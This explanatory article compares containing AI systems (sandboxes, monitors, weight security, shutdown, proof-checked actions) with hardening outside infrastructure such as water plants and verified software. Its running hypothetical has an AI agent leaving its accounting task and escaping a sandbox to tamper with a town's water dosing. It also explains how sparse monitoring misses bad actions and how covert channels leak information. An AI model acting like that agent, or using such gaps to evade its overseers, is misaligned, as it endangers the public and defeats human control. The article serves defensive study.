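# Containing an AI versus hardening the world around it

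## What is the difference between containing an AI and hardening the world?

Containment and world hardening are two ways of preventing an AI system from doing serious harm. Containment secures the place where the AI runs, so that the AI cannot act or spread outside it without permission. World hardening makes outside systems, such as software, power and water supplies, laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and public institutions, harder for any AI or person to attack. Both approaches borrow most of their tools from computer security and engineering, which dealt with human attackers long before anyone worried about hostile AI.

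### One attack, two sets of barriers

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by answering questions and taking actions, such as running programs or sending messages. The agent's job is to repair accounting software, but it instead sets out to change how much of a treatment chemical a town's water plant adds to the supply.

The agent starts inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. If the sandbox has no internet connection, the agent cannot reach the plant. Many useful jobs need some connection, though, so the lab may allow access only to the tools, accounts and websites the repair requires, and to nothing that leads to a water utility. A monitor, which may be a person or another AI, reviews the agent's actions and can stop it. The lab also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up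 a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model. An agent that copied its own weights to an outside computer could keep running there without a sandbox or monitor.

Suppose all of this fails and the agent escapes, meaning that it acts outside its permitted environment, whether or not it copies itself there. It then meets the water utility's own barriers, which the lab does not control. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers operate a plant's pumps and valves. In a public notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency advise utilities to take these controllers off the public internet and put a gateway in front of them, so that every remote connection passes through one guarded point. The controller should also have a strong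 password and a list of the few devices that may communicate with it. Some controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes to the program when set to "run". If a change gets through anyway, staff can find it by comparing the running program with a known good copy, and staff who have practised running the plant by hand can restore service while others make repairs.

Some of the plant's barriers are physical. WaterISAC's *’15CFAM’ is More than FUN with Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)* (2020), a bulletin from the US water sector's security information service, gives the example of an engineer choosing a dosing pump of a size that makes a chemical overdose much less likely, whether the bad command comes from an intruder or a broken sensor. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has built a design method on this idea. Its premise, according to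 Menser's *Securing water systems against cyber-threats* (2025), is that determined attackers will find a way in however many safeguards a system has, so engineers should design it to fail safely. When attackers shut down the control system at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, staff switched to manual operation and customers kept their water. The authority was partly lucky to have old equipment. Most American water systems still rely on analog technology, which makes it easy to return to manual control, but Menser warns that this advantage will fade as utilities modernise.

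Engineers use several barriers so that one failure does not cause disaster, an approach they call defence in depth. The agent in the example has to get past the lab's barriers and then the utility's.

Tests by the security firm Frenos give some evidence of how realistic the example is. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to piece together the steps of an attack. Three models constructed a plan in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others, which Frenos counted as frontier models, did so in only 17.9% to 31.9%. The models planned attacks but did not carry any out. But Frenos used a fairly simple set-up to guide them, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a more capable one could have improved their results.

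Attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed US water systems in July 2026, according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). Most commonly, these systems had a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. The FBI and EPA recorded pressure loss or flooding at some utilities, and CISA (2026) linked the activity to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Neither notice attributes the attacks to an AI.

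Hardening measures such as a gateway or a key switch hinder both human criminals and escaped AIs. Containing an AI in a lab's sandbox does nothing about human criminals or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with or without safeguards. People who download such a model decide for themselves whether to contain it. In the Frenos tests, the strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded 36.2% of the time and the strongest American one 5.2%.

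### Local and broader, guards and bars

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has drawn a useful map of this ground in the seventh essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. It starts from the options that an AI has. These depend on the AI's capabilities and on its environment, and the environment has two parts. The local environment is the setting in which a developer intends to build and use the AI, such as a lab's servers. The broader environment is the rest of the world, including everything an escaped AI could reach. Containment works on the local environment and world hardening on the broader one. (A developer can also work on the capabilities, for instance by trying to remove a model's knowledge of industrial controls. That is neither containment nor hardening.)

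Carlsmith lists many things to do in the broader environment, including improving cybersecurity, biosecurity, resistance to AI-powered persuasion, and international coordination. Calling all of these "hardening" stretches the word considerably, but they would all still be useful after an AI had left the lab.

A second division cuts across the first. Some parts of an environment exist to notice bad behaviour and respond to it, and Carlsmith calls these oversight. Everything else that makes an environment safer is static hardening. In a prison, the guards are oversight and the bars are static. Putting the two divisions together gives four cells, which the water plant can fill:

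| | Local environment | Broader environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | A monitor at the lab reviews the agent's actions and stops it | Plant staff check the controller's program for unauthorised changes and restore the good copy |
| **Static hardening** | A sandbox has no connection to the internet | A dosing pump is of a size that makes an overdose unlikely |

Carlsmith gives a different example of oversight in the broader environment: monitoring the use of computing power worldwide for signs of a rogue AI. The aim would be to find the attacker, whereas the plant's staff watch a target.

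Guards have a large advantage over bars because they only have to recognise bad behaviour while it is happening, whereas whoever builds the bars has to anticipate every way out. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other trying to protect it. The defender might be able to think of any particular theft but still be unable to block all of them in advance.

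But guards are expensive and can be slow. Suppose the lab's monitor checks one action in a thousand, chosen at random, and the agent needs only five bad actions to get out. The chance that the monitor misses all five is 0.999 to the fifth power, or about 99.5%. Checking more actions lowers that chance but costs more. Even then, as Carlsmith points out, the monitor may flag a bad action in the evening, when no human reviewer is available to act on it until the next morning. A well-chosen pump avoids both problems because it limits the dose at every moment with nobody watching, provided that the engineer recognized overdosing as the danger.

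An AI's local environment is usually easier to secure than the wider world because it is specific and limited. A lab can try to ensure that every action its agent takes gets a certain kind of review. Nobody can get comparable guarantees about the whole world. For example, Carlsmith considers it hopeless to try to guarantee that no world leader would ever help a rogue AI. This favours containment, but only for AIs whose developers are willing to contain them.

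Static barriers often consist of software, and software has flaws that testing can miss. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, which states precisely what the program must and must not do. For a dosing controller, the specification might require that the commanded dose never exceed a set limit, whatever messages arrive over the network. Testers could send a million messages and see no failure, and the next message could still cause one. A proof covers every possible message, but it does not cover anything the specification leaves out. If the specification assumes that the plant's sensors are accurate, the proof gives no protection against a false reading. Carlsmith lists formal verification among the ways to harden an AI's local environment, but it can work equally well on systems outside that environment, such as the dosing controller.

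### From confined programs to boxed AIs

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, would be enough. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. Information can also leak through routes that nobody built to carry it, which Lampson named covert channels. For example, a program can encode a message in the amount of work it makes the computer do, and another program can read the message by watching how the computer performs. Covert channels are one kind of side channel, a route for information or influence that a system's designers did not model. Lampson proposed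 listing all the channels and blocking each one, or at least limiting how much it could carry, but doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

Writers on AI took up the question in the 2000s and 2010s under the name "boxing". Lampson's program could only leak data, but a boxed AI might also talk its keepers into letting it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested this in a series of role-played conversations in which he played a boxed superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several, but not all, of the people who played the gatekeeper let it out. A handful of games between volunteers is weak evidence about superintelligence in either direction, but scepticism about boxing spread. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the design of such boxes in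 some detail, and Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's verdict on a boxed superintelligence: "sooner or later, it will out." Many researchers concluded that the worthwhile work was on an AI's goals.

Interest in protecting the targets came later. Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann were among those who argued for securing the world's computer systems. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have since hypothesized that practical safeguards could protect infrastructure even against a superintelligence.

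### Where the line blurs

Containment and world hardening overlap because they can depend on the same software. A lab relies on an operating system, which decides which programs may use which files, memory and devices, to keep an agent inside the sandbox. A power station may run the same operating system and rely on it to keep intruders away from the controls. A flaw in that system weakens both defenses even if nobody has found it, so an engineer who fixes one improves containment and hardens the world at the same time.

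Security for model weights is part of both containment and hardening. Carlsmith puts it under the local environment, where the weights are stored. But a thief who takes the weights can run the model without a monitor or sandbox, and the only remaining barriers are the targets' own defenses. A water utility that has never bought an AI product therefore has a stake in how well an AI lab guards its servers.

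Carlsmith concedes that the distinction becomes unclear when the setting a developer intends for an AI is unclear or extremely broad. If the water utility uses the agent to run its pumps, the plant becomes part of the agent's local environment, and the key switch that kept strangers out becomes part of the agent's containment, even though the switch hasn't changed. An assistant that works on millions of people's own computers is an even harder case, because its permitted environment includes a large part of the outside world.

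A rough test for such cases is whether the barrier would still work if the attack came from a different AI or from a person. The dosing pump passes, but the lab's monitor fails because it watches only the lab's own agent. The operating system passes at the power station and fails in the lab, which seems right because it does a different job in each place.

Carlsmith treats both containment and hardening as forms of "option control", which changes an AI's options while holding its motives fixed. On this account, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best permitted one. Barriers make the rogue option less likely to succeed, so they can change what an AI does without changing its aims. An agent that expects its attempt on the water plant to fail may repair the accounting software instead, but it would still prefer to tamper with the plant and might try if it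 found a way through. Changing that preference is a task for alignment, the effort to give AIs the goals their developers intend. Carlsmith would pursue alignment and barriers together, each as far as it will go, so that each is a safeguard if the other fails.

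## How does containment work, and what does it cost?

A lab that contains an AI normally uses several measures at once, because each one blocks only certain routes and depends on conditions that may not hold. The agent from the water-plant example, whose job is to repair accounting software, can illustrate these measures.

### Restricting and watching the agent

Any program the agent runs must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, each time it opens a file or sends a message. A sandbox makes the kernel block most of these requests. A stricter kind of sandbox runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, which adds a second barrier between the agent and the real machine. Both kinds keep the agent away from the lab's other files and programs, as long as the software enforcing the separation has no exploitable flaw.

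*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) points out that engineers audit the sandboxes in common use but have not formally verified them. Its example is Copy Fail, a flaw that was in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade and lets a program gain privileges it should not have. AI has also made such flaws much easier to find. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them for as little as $50 a run. A lab that keeps such a model in a sandbox therefore relies on the kind of software the model can break.

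The lab can also restrict the machine's connections. The strictest option is an air gap, where the machine has no link to an outside network and people carry data in and out by hand. This works only if staff check what they carry and no forgotten connection remains. If the repair job needs some internet access, the lab can instead use an allowlist, where a go-between computer forwards requests to a few approved addresses and blocks the rest. Containment then depends partly on those sites. A site that supplies files may also let the agent upload data, and someone who has broken into the site can feed the agent harmful instructions. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI labs, would hold all outside data in a staging area until software and a human reviewer have screened it. They concede that nobody yet knows how to screen data reliably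 against a sophisticated attacker.

The lab can limit the agent's permissions on any remaining connections to those its task needs. The agent might read the accounting code and edit a copy, while a person decides whether the copy replaces the original. It can test its repairs on invented customer records. Narrow permissions limit honest mistakes as well as sabotage, but someone has to know in advance what the job requires. People who grant too few permissions get interrupted all day and are tempted to grant more. Permissions can also be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues describe this problem in AI chips, which currently have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining authorised operations to leak data.

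Permission to edit a file allows bad repairs as well as good ones, so a monitor has to tell them apart. A monitor that reads the logs afterwards can spot a pattern, but the damage may already have happened. Requiring approval in advance prevents the damage but takes far more time. If the agent takes 400 actions a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the review takes more than 13 hours. A lab will therefore tend to require approval only for risky actions. This works only if the lab can tell which actions are risky, and the reviewer understands them and keeps paying attention. The computer scientist Erik Meijer, in the talk *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), describes preparing slides alongside a coding agent, which deleted a file when Meijer's attention slipped.

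Two popular ways of monitoring a model are reading its written reasoning and inspecting its internal workings. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index criticized both because "detection is not prevention." Researchers use the term "AI control" for combinations of monitoring, approval and restricted use meant to keep an AI safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm.

### Guarding the weights

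None of these measures affects a copy of the model that runs somewhere else, so the lab has to protect the weights too. Their size makes this easier, because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, far more than the text people want from the model. If the lab installed hardware that let only 10 kilobytes a second leave the machines that hold the weights, one terabyte would take a little over three years to get out. That limit still allows around 1,700 English words a second, so a small research team would hardly notice it, but a public service with millions of customers could not operate under it.

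In 2024 researchers at RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, from government, the security industry and AI companies among others, and set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level names the attackers that a lab could probably stop. SL1 is for amateurs and SL2 for professionals looking for easy targets. The upper levels are the ones that matter most for frontier models:

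| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SL3** | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; sensitive access needs more than one person's approval | 2 |
| **SL4** | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; chips that protect the weights during use | 4 |
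| **SL5** | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about the limit on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. The levels therefore summarize divided expert opinion, and nobody has tested whether a lab that meets every SL4 requirement would keep out a state.

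Two and a half years later, the leading developers are around the middle of the scale. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relates that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of companies' internal models, gives frontier developers broadly the same rating. Anonymous sources are weak evidence for an exact level, but no source reviewed here places either company higher.

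Anthropic once planned for a security standard that "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries," according to an earlier version of its policy quoted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of companies' safety plans. The reviewer doubted that the company was on track. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates recommendations for the whole industry from a roadmap for the company itself, after Anthropic concluded that it might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the US government should take responsibility for the labs' security instead of leaving it as a business decision.

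Thiergart and colleagues want to make SL5 available to labs by 2028 or 2029, so that a lab could switch to it within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would be kept in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only code that the lab has tested and signed could run there, and two people would have to authorise critical operations. AI models would run their research experiments outside the enclaves. The draft also treats a hostile AI as a kind of insider threat. It has no measures specific to that threat yet, though its defences against spies would block many of the same routes.

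Even if a model's weights were perfectly secure, there would be other ways to obtain its capabilities. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor, so the group could use the model without stealing its weights. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models this way. The methods behind a model are harder to protect than the model itself. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can reveal some of these methods in a brief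 conversation or by leaving a screen in view.

### Stopping a run

If monitoring turns up something bad while the weights are still in place, the lab can stop the agent. It has to end the agent's program and any jobs the agent started on other machines. It also has to revoke any credentials the agent holds (the passwords and digital keys that give access to other services), because these keep working after the program ends. The lab can make this easier by issuing keys that expire after an hour unless someone renews them.

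A stop works only if someone notices the problem in time, the lab has a complete list of the credentials it issued, and someone has the authority to act. The ability to shut a model down is of limited use if the person who wants to do it needs permission from someone with a product to launch. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a model's deployment independently of the company's executives. They also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group.

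### Letting an AI act only with a proof

With the layers so far, a reviewer must judge whatever the agent produces, and may judge badly. One proposal replaces much of that judgement with mathematical proof. A person writes a specification, and the AI may affect the world only by submitting a program with a proof that the program meets it. A small piece of software, the proof checker, accepts or rejects the submission. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, because the checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checker can therefore be small enough for people to examine thoroughly, and it makes no difference how clever or dishonest the proof's author is. Max von Hippel's *Proofs, Not Prayers* describes this as a way of boxing an AI and counts it among the techniques of "scalable formal oversight".

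The specification usually has two parts, a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition states what must be true before the program runs, and the postcondition states what must be true when it finishes. (A separate proof has to show that the program does finish, since otherwise a program that runs forever would break no promise about its output.)

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers. The precondition is that the input is a finite list. For the postcondition, the person in charge writes that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. The AI submits a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is valid and the checker accepts it.

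A few obvious repairs also fail. If the output must be as long as the input, a program given 3, 1, 3 can return 0, 0, 0. If the output must also contain the same numbers, but nobody counts them, it can return 1, 1, 3. A specification that works needs two clauses. Writing A for the input and B for the output:

- each number in B is less than or equal to the next one;
- every number occurs exactly as many times in B as in A.

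For the input 3, 1, 3, the only output that satisfies both conditions is 1, 3, 3. The AI can meet this specification with a program that inserts the numbers one at a time into their proper places in a new list. The proof starts from the empty list, which is in order. It then shows that each insertion keeps the list in order, adds that number and changes nothing else. Repeating this step builds a list of any length, so a short argument covers every possible input.

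A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what people need. Say a hospital uses the verified program to rank patients by urgency. The program puts the smallest number first, but on the hospital's scale the largest number marks the sickest patient, who ends up at the bottom of the list even though the program meets its specification. The specification can also miss side channels like Lampson's. The two clauses leave out how long the program takes, so a program that sorts perfectly could still pass on a message through its timing.

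Sorting is unusually easy to specify because the whole job is to turn an input into an output. Specifying that a program will do no harm in the outside world is far harder. A contributor to the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asks how anyone would specify that a program never sets off an unknown bug in some distant database through a series of innocent-looking requests. Forbidding the program to affect anything at all would put it back in a sealed box. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* also doubts that proofs can guarantee the behaviour of physical systems, such as a DNA synthesis machine that must never make a dangerous pathogen, and its author knew of no such guarantee for any engineered system. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, likewise distinguishes the properties people want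 from the specification meant to ensure them.

Writing proofs also takes effort. According to the notes of a *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025) on "formal confinement", the leading models of June 2025 did it poorly, and the extra work of verification was a separate burden. The result about models is now dated, because less than a year later Moon and Varshney had language models write the specification, a model of the software and the proof for a working agent framework, the software that turns an AI's decisions into actions.

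Moon and Varshney prove once that the layer around the AI enforces a policy, whereas the approach above has the AI prove things about its own programs. They assume nothing about the AI except that it picks actions from a fixed menu, so the proof has to work for every action it could pick, in any order. For example, a policy might let an agent send at most ten messages a day, all to approved addresses. The layer keeps a count of the day's messages, starting at zero. When the agent asks to send a message, the layer sends it and adds one to the count only if the count is below ten and the address is approved. Because the count starts at zero and rises by one only when it is below ten, it can never exceed ten, however capable or malicious the agent is.

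Real software is messier than this, so Moon and Varshney describe the layer in two ways, as a simple abstract model and as a detailed account of how the software operates. They prove that the abstract model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then prove that each step of the detailed version matches a step of the abstract one and obeys the policy whenever that step does, so the detailed version obeys the policy too. They compare the result to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which fall by gravity when operators lose control, whatever the cause.

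The theorem holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified layer, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can exploit a flaw in the operating system or hardware to bypass that layer, the guarantee doesn't cover those actions. People also still have to trust the policy, the verification tools, and the match between modelled and real events. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend an ordinary sandbox underneath. Their method replaces the weak assumption that the AI will behave with several smaller assumptions about conventional software, which engineers at least know how to inspect.

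### Every useful channel is a possible way out

The ten-message proof covers the number of messages and where they go, but not their content. That gap is hard to avoid because the agent is useful only if its messages can contain something new. The main drawback of containment is that a completely sealed AI can't escape but is useless to its owner, and every channel that makes it useful might also let it do harm.

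*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines keeping that channel very narrow by building an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Its keepers could isolate it physically, limit who talks to it, and reset it after each question so that it could not build up a plan over many conversations. The paper concludes that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI free to act, but still dangerous. It could still affect the world through people who carried out its advice.

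How dangerous a contained AI is depends partly on how much it can say. One yes-or-no answer can convey either of two messages, while twenty can convey any of about a million (2^20). A single yes or no is too short to hide a working computer program, but a false answer to some questions could still be disastrous. A 10,000-word engineering plan has plenty of room for a hidden flaw, and it is also the sort of answer people would build an advanced AI to get.

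Proofs ease this trade-off where people can specify what a good answer is. A lab can accept a long, incomprehensible sorting program from an AI it distrusts, because the checker will catch any output that breaks the specification. It cannot do the same with strategic advice or a persuasive essay. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from what their method can guarantee, and von Hippel admits that formal oversight would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon.

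Most developers are moving away from oracles and toward agents, because an agent that can run code, browse the web and send messages saves its users more work. The higher security levels would also slow the developers themselves. RAND warned that SL4 would reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. Under the SL5 draft, transfers that exceed an enclave's data limit would travel on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may rule out training one model across several sites. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the recent security reviews, warns that stronger security could cost OpenAI and Anthropic a great deal.

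### Should containment be the main strategy?

Some people think containment is worth these drawbacks and would make it the first line of defence, mainly because it doesn't require anyone to know what an AI wants. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which models with deliberately planted bad behaviour kept it through standard safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer. If training and inspection are this unreliable, it makes sense to work on barriers that hold whatever the AI's motives. Advocates add that containment can improve gradually. Closing half the ways out at least gains a lab some time, whereas an AI with nearly the right goals might still be catastrophic. To keep an AI from manipulating its keepers, they suggest short shifts, dry and impersonal outputs, and staff who have no power to release it.

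The claim about degrees is the weakest part of this case. Closing half the exits stops an agent that tries them at random or causes trouble by accident. An agent that searches systematically will find the other half, and may not be delayed for long. Partial containment is therefore most useful against careless or only moderately capable AIs. Whether any box could hold a superintelligence is a separate question.

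Critics also doubt that companies will accept strict containment while their competitors sell less restricted agents. Advocates mostly agree, and answer that governments should require containment, as they require safety measures at nuclear power plants. The companies' recent record supports the critics. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some had made those promises depend on what competitors do. Competition discourages both pauses and sandboxes, because a company that adopts either one alone loses ground to its competitors.

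Containment also becomes harder to maintain when it works. If an agent operates behind tight restrictions for a year without incident, its owner has good commercial reasons to loosen them. But that record is weak evidence of what the agent would do with more freedom, since a hostile agent that expected an attack to fail would have behaved just as well. If containment were the main strategy, every lab with a dangerous model would have to keep resisting that commercial pressure for as long as nobody could verify the model's goals.

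## How is the world hardened, and how far has the work got?

World hardening depends on the people who build and run everything an attacker might target, rather than on AI labs holding back. These people are a much larger group than the labs, and most of their hardening work so far has gone into software. They can find and fix flaws one at a time, use programming languages that make certain kinds of flaw impossible, prove important components correct, or separate systems so that a breach in one doesn't spread to the others.

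### Finding and fixing flaws

Most security work consists of finding a flaw, writing a patch and persuading people to install it. Each patch fixes one flaw on the machines that receive it, but it doesn't fix the flaws nobody has found, and it can't stop programmers from adding another of the same kind the following week. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) call this cycle "patch and pray" in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. They note that the software inside vehicles and machinery is especially hard to patch, partly because of the rules for certifying it.

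*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives examples of how fast AI now finds software flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and the browser's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as highly severe. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

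By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* by the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) by the security news site Krebs on Security. That is more than the company had fixed in any earlier full year.

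These numbers are partly good news. The flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and Microsoft's customers are safer once they install the fixes. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and this share has hardly changed. But the total has more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has more than doubled too. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts machines without the fix at risk. And flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed, as has happened in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software with AI.

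ARIA describes patching as a cat-and-mouse game that favours the attacker, because defenders have to secure every way in while an attacker needs only one working chain of flaws. It would rather get rid of whole categories of flaw at once.

### Languages that rule out a kind of flaw

Many serious flaws come from the way the programming language C handles memory. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 16-character name and somebody sends it 40 characters. C does not check the length itself, so unless the programmer added a check, the extra 24 characters overwrite whatever is next in memory. This is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to use it to take over the program. A similar missing check caused Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in widely used encryption software in 2014. It let attackers read secret keys without leaving a trace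 (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, *The HACMS program*, 2017).

A memory-safe language prevents this mistake. Either the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) rejects the program, or the program stops before it writes outside its space. Rust is a well-known example. Another is Ivory, which the firm Galois created for aircraft software. Ivory fixes the length of every list in advance and bans the arithmetic on memory addresses that C allows.

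A memory-safe program can still do the wrong thing. A dosing controller written in Ivory would not have buffer overflows, but it would accept commands from anyone who connected if its programmer had forgotten to require a password. Somebody also has to rewrite the old code, and rewriting can introduce other kinds of mistakes.

An automatic checker can rule out a few types of error in existing code that nobody is going to rewrite. Facebook runs one called Infer on every change its programmers make to its phone apps. The check takes less than ten minutes, and the programmer must deal with whatever Infer finds before the change can go in. Infer achieves this speed by checking for little more than attempts to use missing data and failures to release memory and other resources.

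### Proving a component correct

Formal verification can establish much more, but only about what the specification covers. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small part of an operating system that has to run with full privileges). Its developers proved that its C code behaves exactly as specified. According to seL4's *Verification* page, this proof rules out buffer overflows, memory leaks and other common errors without a separate proof for each.

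seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability works like a key that identifies one object, such as a block of memory or a channel to another program, and also states what the holder may do with it. A program that holds no capability for an object cannot affect it. The developers proved that no program can ever gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, and that no program can change another's data unless the policy allows it. With a stricter set-up, they also proved that no program can learn about another without permission.

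Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof assumes that about 600 lines of low-level code are correct. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as described, and they do not cover information that leaks through timing.

A test of C compilers illustrates how much such assumptions matter. In 2011 the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs that a tool had found by feeding compilers random programs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developer had proved that it translates programs correctly. The bugs in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the description of the hardware, which the proof assumed to be correct. The tool spent about six years of computing time on CompCert without getting the verified part to translate a program wrongly, though it found such errors in every other compiler it tested.

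### Separating systems

A typical car in the 2010s had between 30 and 100 small computers. Researchers showed in 2010 that the networks joining them were all connected, so an attacker who got into one computer could replace the software on all the others. An attacker could therefore use a flaw in the entertainment system to interfere with the brakes. In 2015 two other researchers took control of a moving Jeep remotely, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

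Engineers can avoid this by dividing a system into parts that communicate only through a few narrow channels. An attacker can still exploit the flaw in the entertainment system, but the damage stops at the boundary. The attacker can also send false information through the permitted channels, so whatever receives it has to check it. The boundary itself is usually software, which may have its own flaws. A flaw there exposes every part behind it at once, which makes the boundary an obvious candidate for a proof.

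### The HACMS experiment

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried these methods together in the 2010s in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). It hired professional attackers, known as a red team, to break into vehicles before and after engineers rebuilt their software. The two main aircraft were a commercial hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

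Before the rebuild, the red team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. It took over the quadcopter in flight. It compromised the helicopter's software in less than an hour, according to Cofer and colleagues. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by members of the seL4 team, the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

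The engineers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code, much of it written in Ivory. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or came from someone without the right credentials. The red team spent another six weeks trying to break in by radio, again with access to all the source code, and failed.

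A later test was much harsher. The quadcopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground, now ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the verified code for important tasks, and the other held ordinary Linux and unverified camera software, as a stand-in for the old code that most real systems contain. DARPA gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as though an earlier attack had already succeeded there. After six weeks, the attackers had not escaped that partition or disrupted the flying on either aircraft. They also attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was in the air, which destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

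In February 2017 the helicopter flew a routine mission near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a maintenance device. The attack damaged some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA says that two test pilots were on board and presents their presence as a sign of its confidence in the software.

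Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, gradually. They first put all the old mission software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, but it allowed them to split the software next into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the most important pieces to run directly on seL4 and left the camera software in a virtual machine. Finally, the team worked out what an attacker who controlled each piece could do. An attacker in the networking component, for example, could tamper with messages, but the messages were encrypted and the aircraft would reject a false command.

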